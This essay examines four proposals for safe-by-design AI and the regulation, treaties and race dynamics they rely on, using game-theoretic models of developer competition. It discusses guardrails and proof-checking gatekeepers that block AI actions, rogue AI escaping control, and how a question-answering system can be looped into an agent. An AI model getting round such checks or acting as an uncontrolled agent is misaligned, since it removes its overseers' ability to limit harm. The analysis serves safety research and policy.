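# What non-agentic and provably safe AI proposals need from regulation and competition

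## Four proposals for AI that is safe by design

Safe-by-design AI is a loose name for research programmes that try to build powerful AI systems whose structure rules out certain dangers. AI companies usually train a large neural network first, then test it to find out what it does and correct the faults they find. Four safe-by-design proposals appeared between February 2023 and February 2025: cognitive emulation, from the London company Conjecture; provably safe systems, from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro; Safeguarded AI, from ARIA, a British government research agency; and Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

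Much of the motive for these proposals is distrust of testing, which can show that a system has a fault but does little to show that it has none. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They want AI safety to improve as bridge safety did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is slightly too optimistic, because bridge builders could draw on established mechanics, and large neural networks have no theory of that strength yet.

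### What makes a system an agent

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions in the world over many steps. A program that receives a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass is an agent. A program that forecasts tomorrow's rain is not. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, break agency down into three properties, each a matter of degree:

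- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and to reason with it.
- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and still have no way to act on the world.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, together with behaviour that favours the preferred outcome.

The last of these is the hardest to define. A chess engine has it because the engine favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities lacks it, because the data alone determine the best answer. If its designers count errors on one class double, the classifier becomes biased towards avoiding those errors, which this definition treats as a small preference. A language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goal of its own, but further training on human approval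 can give it one. So can scaffolding, which is ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs and new observations back to it. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on both how people train the network and how they use it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of an AI only if it has all three properties, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most such risks. In *The Scientist AI*, a later account from the same project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the more cautious claim that removing one property "substantially reduces" the risks. This claim is easier to defend because no useful system has zero affordances. Even a machine that only answers questions influences the people who read the answers. Non-agentic AI therefore means a system built to answer or predict, with no goals of its own and few ways to act.

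### Scientist AI

Bengio's group proposed Scientist AI in February 2025, and the organisation LawZero is now building it. The system is meant to be highly intelligent, with no goals and very few ways to act on the world. The original version has two parts. The first is a world model, an explicit model of how the environment behaves, which generates causal theories that could explain a set of observations. The second is an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

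The rule for these probabilities is Bayesian. Each theory T receives a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data D and on how short it is. With L for the length of the theory in bits:

weight of T ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

Ten extra bits thus cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The inference machine answers a question by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two theories have equal weight, and the chance that a new drug damages the liver is 40% under one and zero under the other, the machine's answer is 20%. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the second theory and predict no danger, and Bengio and colleagues regard such overconfidence as a safety hazard in itself.

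The same rule is meant to keep the machine from having goals. Given the world model, each question has one correct probability, so the machine has no room to choose an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues also argue, though they say this needs more research, that a theory with a hidden agenda would lose weight because describing the agenda would take extra bits. Forecasts that change what they forecast are a harder case. If publishing an election forecast moves votes, several forecasts might each come true once published, and choosing between them would be a way of influencing events. The proposed remedy is to ask for the probability assuming that the answer has no such influence.

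Fornasiere and colleagues later revised the design so that a generator produces hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be free of preferences. Its training data attribute each claim to a source, so it can learn that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth" without accepting that false claim. Its training also excludes any signal about how its predictions affected the world, so it cannot learn to favour predictions for their effects. This requires accurate answers to questions about what would have happened if the estimator had made a different prediction, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting these answers remains an open problem.

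Scientist AI has three intended uses: to help human scientists, to help researchers build more intelligent systems safely, and to serve as a guardrail. A guardrail is a separate AI that estimates the chance that a proposed action is harmful and blocks the action if that chance exceeds a threshold. For example, if an agent told not to damage company data proposes to delete old backups, the guardrail generates the plausible readings of the instruction, some of which count backups as data. It then estimates the probability that the deletion violates at least one of these readings. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. They plan to make a first version by adapting existing language models, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

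Scientist AI's proposers also acknowledge that its non-agentic design can be undone. A user could ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. A few lines of code to run this loop would make the non-agentic system the core of an agent.

### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023, Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI that solves problems by the steps a person would use, so that people can follow and correct them. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) contrasts this with a language model such as GPT-4, which may give a wrong answer that its user has no way to notice.

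Conjecture's design uses libraries of components that each work at roughly human level, instead of ever-larger models. It keeps a human in the loop rather than relying on autonomous agents or swarms of them. It replaces large black boxes with small modules, each built for a specific piece of reasoning that the designers have spelled out. It also avoids training the whole system's behaviour end to end, because the developers would not understand the resulting goals. In terms of Bengio's three properties, Conjecture caps intelligence and restricts affordances, while Scientist AI leaves intelligence uncapped and tries to remove goals.

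Conjecture promised a general and useful system that would combine people, AI components and ordinary software, and would be deliberately weaker than superintelligence. It would not be foolproof. Conjecture expects a well-made system to replace the risk of misalignment, where an AI pursues aims that nobody intended, with the risk of misuse by people. This proposal is the least specified of the four. Conjecture initially withheld most technical details because, it said, other developers were racing toward more general systems. The case for safety rests on people's familiarity with human reasoning, which may not extend to a thousand human-level components running at high speed, even if each step were readable.

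### What a proof can cover

The other two proposals rely on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, an exact written statement of what the system must or must not do. A computer checks each step of the proof. A water tank with an electric heater shows how the method works.

- **Specification:** the water never exceeds 80 degrees.
- **World model:** in one minute the water warms by at most 2 degrees if the heater is on, and does not warm if it is off. The thermometer is accurate.
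- **Controller:** once a minute, read the thermometer. Below 78 degrees, switch the heater on for the next minute; otherwise switch it off.

Suppose the water is at 80 degrees or less at some reading. If it is below 78, the heater goes on, and the water gains at most 2 degrees and stays below 80. If it is at 78 or more, the heater goes off and the water gets no warmer. In both cases the water is still at 80 or less at the next reading, and the same reasoning applies. Water that starts at or below 80 degrees therefore never exceeds 80. This argument covers every possible run of the tank, however long, which no number of trial runs could do.

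But the proof covers the tank only as the world model describes it. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, it shows 77 when the water is at 80, so the heater goes on and the water may reach 82. The error is in the world model, not the proof. The specification can also leave something out. A controller that never switches the heater on satisfies this one but supplies only cold water.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so even a small ε can greatly weaken a guarantee over many steps. For a tank whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any given minute, this lower bound is about 87% over a day and 36% over a week.

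"Harm" is harder to specify than the tank's "80 degrees" because it has no exact meaning, and whether a chatbot's advice will harm someone depends on facts about that person and the world that no rule about the chatbot's wording can capture. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from none at all, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. They rank world models on a similar scale, from unexamined assumptions to models verified against the laws of physics. Because human behaviour is too complicated to predict exactly, they suggest that the model list a range of things people might do, and that the proof hold for each of them.

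One objection is that the world is too complex for any world model to be accurate enough. Proponents reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. That seems right, but writing an assumption down does not make it true, and a proof can make a weak assumption look more credible than it is.

### Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", set out the Safeguarded AI programme for ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in February 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives a budget of £59 million over four years. The plan centres on a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI act only if the action carries a checked safety guarantee.

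*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the work in stages. Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, first help human experts write a mathematical model of one particular setting, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of safety within it. The specification might limit the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. Developers then train an AI to run the grid, in a form suited to verification. Another AI searches for a proof that the grid controller stays within the limit. It produces a proof certificate, a record of the argument complete enough for a small, simple program to check. The AI that finds the proof can be opaque, because people have to trust the checker, the model and the specification instead.

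Under the plan, software compares incoming data with the world model while the system runs, to detect when the model no longer matches reality. If verification of the main controller fails, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations.

A gatekeeper and a guardrail both sit between an AI and the world. A strict gatekeeper requires a proof, while a guardrail makes an estimate. This distinction became less clear when Dalrymple widened the programme to accept certain estimates that only approach the correct probability as computation grows.

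By its end, the programme was meant to demonstrate an AI that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. A natural candidate was balancing the electricity grid, which cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3 by ARIA's figures. Dalrymple hoped that success would persuade scientists everywhere that AI with quantitative guarantees was practical, and that such systems could eventually help defend society against rogue AI. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the programme has since shifted its focus from the gatekeeper to verification tools and societal resilience.

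### Provably safe systems

Safeguarded AI puts a gatekeeper around one application at a time. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building something similar into machines throughout the world. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. To this they add provably compliant hardware, such as a graphics chip that runs only code with a valid proof. "Provable contracts" would extend the check to physical acts. Secure hardware inside a drone or a DNA synthesiser would verify that an action complies with set rules before the device could carry it out.

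Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The group would have to defeat every layer of protection: the design software would not produce a molecule without a proof of its safety, the data centre would not run an uncertified program, the synthesiser would not start, and the drones would not fly.

The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding them is hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for a large part of mathematics fits into 300 lines of code. No matter how intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove something false to a sound checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the search, partly by splitting proofs into pieces. Replacing one search through 2^40 candidates with two searches through 2^20 each cuts the number of attempts from roughly a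 trillion to about two million. They also expected most deployed software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Neural networks would do the learning, and other AI tools would then extract what they had learned and rewrite it as code better suited to proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to AI that humans can be sure of controlling. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, some way to make it unsafe must exist, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it. This logic is sound for a formal description of a computer, but it may not hold for a physical chip, because an attacker can heat it, irradiate it or take it apart in ways the description may not cover. They list provable detection of tampering among the problems still to solve, along with provably accurate sensors, which is the problem of the tank's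 faulty thermometer on a much larger scale. People would also still have to write the specification, and Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is far harder to formalise than a rule against logging in without a password.

### The builders of other systems

Even if one of these designs works exactly as its inventors hope, it does little about people who build something else. A proof about one water tank does not apply to the tank next door. A Scientist AI can block a dangerous action only if the agent's owner has chosen to send the action through it, and a gatekeeper protects only the grid whose operator installed it. Conjecture's readable components would not prevent a rival from training the large black box that Conjecture declined to train. Provably compliant chips come closest to reaching other people's AI, but they constrain only the code that runs on them, and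 someone with a warehouse of older chips could run anything. An unrestricted agent may well also be more capable, cheaper, or available sooner.

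## Why a safe system does not by itself make a safe world

The hope that safe-by-design AI will end the danger from AI rests on a short argument:

1. Someone can build an AI system that is both safe and highly capable.
2. They will build it in time, before an unsafe system causes a catastrophe.
3. Therefore the dangerous period ends.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because a safe design does not stop other people from building something else. If one laboratory finishes a safe system in 2030 and another loses control of a dangerous agent in 2031, the catastrophe happens even though a safe system already exists. The argument also needs the premise that nobody else's system causes a catastrophe once the safe system exists.

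This missing premise is much stronger than the two stated ones. One group can make those true by succeeding once, but the missing premise becomes false if any group, anywhere, ever fails. The gap isn't specific to safe-by-design AI, because a company that perfectly aligned its own general-purpose agents would have no more control over anyone else's.

The first safe system might give its owners enough power to stop all other developers, but the dangerous period would then end because the owners chose to use that power, not because the system was safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a plan of this kind, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. The MIRI team considers the plan unacceptably dangerous. Its difficulties include turning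 a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries and avoiding a war on the way. The approach also suits the four proposals badly. Conjecture's design deliberately stops short of superintelligence, and a Scientist AI only answers questions, so people would have to stop the other developers themselves.

### Three ways to supply the missing premise

For someone else's agent to cause a catastrophe, its builder must be free to build it, the builder must want to build it, and the agent must get past any defences. Restraint is meant to prevent the first condition, competition the second, and protection the third.

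Restraint means forbidding dangerous agents, by law within a country and by treaty between countries, and catching people who build them anyway. Competition means selling safer systems that customers prefer, so that unsafe agents attract few buyers and little investment. It does not deter builders who want what a safer system refuses to do, such as a criminal group that wants a hacking tool. Protection means making sure that unsafe agents fail when they appear, for instance by securing power grids against intrusion. Having a safe system does not guarantee that protection. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hostile AI could prepare a contagious virus in secret, and that defenders with equally intelligent AI might still need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine.

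Each proposal needs people other than the system's designers to act. A governance precondition is anything governments, firms or markets must do for a proposal to reach its end state or stay there. The end state is the situation that the proposers would count as success and that would end the dangerous period.

Some conditions are needed to reach a plan's end state and others to maintain it. Suppose a plan aims for a world in which all powerful AI runs on provably compliant chips. To get there, governments would have to make chip manufacturers adopt the new design and would have to deal with the ordinary chips already in use. Inspectors would then have to keep visiting factories for decades, because a single country could undo the result by quietly returning to ordinary chips. A research subsidy for proof tools would make success more likely, but the plan could succeed without one.

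Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on global rules once they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. If they are right, Scientist AI would make restraint more likely, but governments would still have to negotiate and enforce the rules. Even an agreement would not settle everything. The MIRI team, which favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI, lists "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

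### Restraint when many developers can build

If many developers could break a ban, each must be very likely to comply for the ban to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers can build a dangerous agent and that each independently has a 95% chance of complying with a ban. The probability that all of them comply is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one would probably break the ban even though each is likely to comply. If each has a 99% chance of complying, the probability that all do rises to about 82%. For a 95% chance that all 20 comply, each would need about a 99.7% chance of complying.

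Protection improves these odds considerably. If defences stop 80% of breaches, a developer with a 95% chance of complying has a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.2) of causing a breach that isn't stopped. The chance of no unstopped breach among 20 such developers is again about 82%. Competition reduces the number of developers who want to build agents. If safer products sell so well that 15 of the 20 lose interest, the ban has to restrain only the other five.

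| Developers who might build | Compliance of each | Breaches that defences stop | Chance of no unstopped breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | none | 36% |
| 20 | 99% | none | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 95% | none | 77% |
| 5 | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | none | 37% |

With 100 developers, 99% compliance is about as weak as 95% compliance with 20. The MIRI team likewise argues that as powerful AI spreads, more people can do frontier development, and a pause becomes harder to coordinate.

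These figures do not give the chance of a catastrophe, since a breach may not lead to one. They also assume that developers decide independently, which they do not. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance of full compliance would be 95%, not 36%. But developers' influence on each other can also reduce compliance, because news that one has cheated may lead the rest to do the same. The risk also accumulates over time. If the chance of getting through one year without an unstopped breach is 82%, and nothing improves, the chance of getting through ten years is about 13%.

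### The safety tax in a game between two developers

Whether a developer complies depends partly on the safety tax, which is the capability, speed, money or time it gives up by choosing the safer design. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses the related term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer loses to safety testing. The safety tax varies with the design and the task, but a simple game shows how it affects behaviour.

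Suppose two developers share a market worth 100 (all numbers are illustrative). If both sell the safer design, or both sell agents, they get 50 each. If only one sells agents, that developer gets 80 and the other gets 20. Choosing the safer design costs a developer 30 in sales, whatever the rival does. Each developer that builds agents has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A catastrophe costs each developer L, whoever causes it. If both build agents, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

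With L at 200, one developer's expected results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 0 |
| Build agents | 60 | 12 |

The two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building agents, whatever the other does, so both build them and get 12 each, although each would get 50 if neither did.

A larger L can make holding back the better choice. Against a rival who holds back, building agents gains 30 in sales and adds a 10% chance of losing L, so it is worthwhile only if L is below 300. Against a rival who builds, it also gains 30 but raises the risk only from 10% to 19%, so it is worthwhile if 0.09 × L is less than 30, or L is below about 333. Whatever the rival does, a developer therefore does better to build if L is below 300 and to hold back if L is above about 333. Between those values, each developer does better to hold back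 only if the other does. Two outcomes are then stable, one in which both hold back and one in which both build, and the developers must trust each other enough to reach the first, which is better.

This middle range is narrow here because the agents are fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If each had a 50% chance of causing one, the range would run from 60 to 120. When a rival builds an agent that dangerous, a catastrophe may well happen anyway, so a developer who holds back alone achieves less.

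Now suppose the safer design improves, so that a lone agent-builder takes only 60 of the market and leaves 40. The tax falls from 30 to 10, and the thresholds fall to 100 and about 111. With L still at 200, both developers hold back out of self-interest, without any law or treaty. Technical work can therefore supply part of the missing premise if it makes the safer design good enough. This is probably the best reply that builders of safe systems have. But it assumes that all developers judge the risk alike. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% instead of 10% would keep building until L reached about 1,000, even with the smaller tax.

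### Racing to the Precipice

In the two-developer game, each developer chooses whether to build agents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models developers who all build but choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters much more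 to who wins than lowering safety does.

Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it wins, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ equals 1/n, so each team chooses

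s = µ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level, while a greater importance of skill raises it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
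|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, two bitter rivals who know nothing about where they stand take full precautions, but the same rivals have a 42% chance of disaster once they know exactly where they stand. This is because a team with a close rival can see how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. For example, suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping just below 0.2. It would do so because it prefers an almost 20% chance of success to a rival's victory, which it values at zero. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. Teams that know nothing don't react this way because they can't tell a close race from an easy one.

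It is safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But if each team knows its own, making every team's capability public can lower the risk when enmity (e) is low and skill (µ) matters less. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everyone's is public.

This model is not good evidence that governments should encourage secrecy among AI companies, because its teams choose their safety level only once. They can use information to cut corners but not to reward a rival's caution. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed as they watch each other, and there hidden capabilities have the opposite effect. A firm that can develop in secret for a while builds a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it is more tempted to break a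 mutual slowdown. The later model seems closer to the present AI industry, in which companies release new systems repeatedly and can change course after seeing what others do.

### Developers who share the danger

Self-interest may not stop AI developers from racing, even though they would die too if one of their systems killed everyone. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster scores 0 for every team, including the one that caused it, but the teams still cut safety because they also care about who wins.

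Sharing the danger does change the outcome if the danger is large enough. A LessWrong post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a threshold. Let q be the probability that a superintelligent AI causes doom, W the value of winning and D the loss from doom, with a mutual pause worth zero. A side gains by breaking the pause only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D. If D is nine times W, q must be below 10% for this to hold. Above that level, each side prefers to pause as long as the other does. The post notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both publicly given probabilities of 10% or more.

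The result depends heavily on how much a leader fears doom (D) relative to how much they value victory (W). A commenter on the post objected that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever. For a leader who valued victory as much as they feared doom, the threshold would be 50%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first is worth A and reaching it second is worth B. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country harms both by an amount c. Before subtracting c, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)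 × (A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both staying at the baseline is stable, but so is both accelerating, because a country whose rival accelerates suffers c whatever it does. A large enough shared danger therefore makes mutual restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each country would also need a reliable way to verify what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma.

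At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would support pausing if all his rivals were certain to do the same. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives can say such things without committing their companies to anything, so these statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

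*Racing to Ruin* models how firms that share the danger may stop, but too late. Each firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm's progress. Suppose a year of development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50%, and a year of its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 25%. If both advance together, each gains at a net rate of only 25%, so they would do best to stop together once the annual rate of disaster passes 0.25. But a firm deciding alone weighs the risk against its full 50% gain, so it continues until the rate reaches 0.5. This happens even if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational.

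The result can be worse if either condition fails. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, an endless race can sustain itself. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

A danger that builds up gradually is also easy to discount at each step. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which an unsafe move earns 2.4 in a round and a safe one earns 1 if the other player is safe. If the other player is unsafe, the figures are 2 and 0.6. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, before accounting for the chance that accumulated risk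 wipes out their winnings. If that chance exceeds about 13%, both would do better to play safe throughout, even though an unsafe move earns more in every round.

Tan goes further and argues that even an enormous shared danger may not deter racing. In his model, the two sides are already racing, and each compares coming first with coming second. If leading is worth 80 and following is worth 20, leading is better by 60. A catastrophe would hit both sides alike, so an expected loss of 100 lowers both values equally and leaves the difference at 60. An expected loss of 10,000 would leave the same difference, so both sides still hurry.

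The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that somebody is certain to deploy. If the competitors can still jointly choose not to, the catastrophe is no longer part of both outcomes being compared, and its size matters again. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI developers still have a joint way to stop. A developer convinced that they don't will behave as Tan predicts and help make that belief true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing raises the chance that opponents will race as well.

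Self-interest is also limited because a developer would bear only a small part of the total loss from a catastrophe. In Tan's two-player race, the total is twice the loss that either player counts. In reality, almost all of the loss would fall on people who are not developers. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a mutual slowdown would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to others into account.

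In the same paper, the two firms risk disaster only when their AI is more advanced than the current state of safety allows. Faster safety progress makes a slowdown easier to sustain, but it may not be enough. If the risk grows in proportion to the gap between AI and safety, a race between the firms can remain self-sustaining even when safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

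## What the proposals say they need from everyone else

Better safety research may not end a race by itself, so the designers of safe systems also depend on what other people do. In their founding documents, they quietly assume that governments will meet some governance preconditions, but they address others openly. A designer can state a precondition as part of the plan, leave it for others to meet, replace it with technology that would make it unnecessary, or assume it without saying so.

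### What would count as success

Dalrymple gives the most precise definition of success. Safeguarded AI succeeds if, in under 15 years, its tools help society defend itself against rogue AI (AI that has escaped human control) well enough to make the risk acceptable. It would then be safe to "unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents", so the restriction to systems with safety guarantees would be temporary.

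Tegmark and Omohundro want their restriction to last. In their vision, the only artificial general intelligence that anyone ever deploys consists of proof-carrying code.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the post that announced the agenda, aims more modestly for "predictably boundable systems", whose abilities developers can forecast and limit. Researchers would use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Conjecture hoped this would end the dangerous period before anyone deployed the first AGI.

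Bengio and colleagues describe a direction more than an end state. They hope that non-agentic AI will deliver the benefits of AI without the risks of the present course. Their one condition is that humanity must either choose not to build superintelligent agents or find out how to make them safe by design before building them.

All of these aims involve other people's systems. "Before the first AGI", for example, is a deadline that the fastest competitor controls. The main preconditions are these:

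| Proposal | What has to happen | How the designers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Countries jointly stop racing towards superintelligent agents | Stated |
| Scientist AI | Laws deter people from turning the system into an agent | Left to others |
| Safeguarded AI | Leading developers agree to use superhuman AI only with guarantees | Stated |
| Safeguarded AI | Developers can check each other's systems | Replaced by technology |
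| Safeguarded AI | No third party races while the others hold back | Assumed in silence |
| Provably safe systems | Someone polices the safety rules | Replaced by technology |
| Provably safe systems | Governments make all chip suppliers adopt the new hardware | Stated in part, then left to others |
| Cognitive emulation | Faster developers do not deploy AGI first | Assumed in silence |

### Coordination and persuasion

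Bengio and colleagues say developers build agents partly for profit, citing an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has yet invested in it. They also point to military rivalry and the human tendency to believe that whatever serves one's interests is also right. They compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both superpowers risked a nuclear war to gain a strategic advantage, and conclude that "the only solution to such tragic 'games' is global coordination".

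That is an explicit governance precondition. Scientist AI itself would make agreement easier.

In the paper's abstract, Bengio and colleagues emphasize persuasion instead, hoping to "motivate researchers, developers, and policymakers to favor this safer path". Persuasion alone may not coordinate developers, because one that accepts every argument about the danger may still build agents if it expects its rivals to do so, as in the two-developer game. Persuasion helps if it convinces developers that the loss would be large enough to outweigh the gain, or if it convinces policymakers, who can bind many developers at once.

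Arguments about human safety will also fail to persuade some people. The group itself says that some operators may decide that profit or malicious goals justify the risk to everyone else, and that a few would like AI to replace humanity. These arguments can win support for an agreement, but someone would still have to enforce it against those who reject its purpose.

The other precondition is that nobody turns the Scientist AI itself into an agent, which a user could do with a few lines of code. Bengio and colleagues mention military and economic motives for doing this. They propose to prevent it with technical guardrails, security measures, and laws or regulation.

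These measures cover different cases. A guardrail can block a customer's request for the next step in building a weapon. It does not stop a thief who copies the model and removes the guardrail, so the owner also needs good security. Neither measure restrains an owner who wants an agent, so the plan also needs law. If that owner is a defence ministry, even national law may not be enough, and the plan again needs international coordination. Bengio's group can build the guardrails but must leave the legislation to others.

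Bengio and colleagues are similarly open about defence, saying that detecting rogue systems and preparing countermeasures need much more attention. "Quietly" is therefore an unfair description of their paper, though a fairer one of the abstract, which mentions neither coordination nor regulation and which many more people will read.

### A demonstration that would change the race

Safeguarded AI came with what Dalrymple called an "aspirational theory of change", a detailed account of how technical success would change other people's behaviour. The programme has since moved away from that plan, but the 2024 thesis is still useful because it gives numbers for its assumptions.

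It began with the programme's planned demonstration, for example on an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped that this would help bring about a global scientific consensus on four points:

- Developers can feasibly use frontier AI only inside systems that provide such guarantees.
- These systems can eventually defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to make the risk acceptable.
- They can do so in less than 15 years.
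- Along the way, they can deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

This consensus would create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The main AI players could then agree to follow the safe path until the dangerous period was over.

An appendix to the thesis models the decision as a game between two players, who each choose the safe path or mainstream AI. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that works is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. The safe path takes T years. During that time it yields only a fraction a of what unrestricted AI would, and afterwards it yields the full amount. If γ is the value today of one unit received in a year, the safe path is worth

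V = (1 − γ^T) × a + γ^T

Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33% a year, the US federal funds rate at the time, and gives mainstream AI a 50% chance of causing an accident. A player who races against a safe rival almost always wins, so racing is worth about 0.5. If the safe path carries almost no risk of accident, a player whose rival stays on it does better by staying on it too whenever V is above 0.5.

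| View of the safe path | Years needed | Share of value meanwhile | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 |

A safe path that takes 15 years and delivers 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime has a V of 0.49, so the thresholds in the hoped-for consensus are almost exactly where cooperation becomes worthwhile. Speed matters more than early profit. A safe path that took 10 years and earned nothing in the meantime would still have a V of 0.59, while one that took 20 years would have to deliver about 23% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime to reach 0.5.

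The programme could therefore make cooperation rational without making it certain. A player who stays on the safe path while the other races very probably loses, so the outcome is stable whether both race or both hold back, as in the middle range of the two-developer game. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Dalrymple also uses the term, and claims only that the new equilibrium would enable an agreement. Someone would still have to negotiate one and give each side reason to trust the other.

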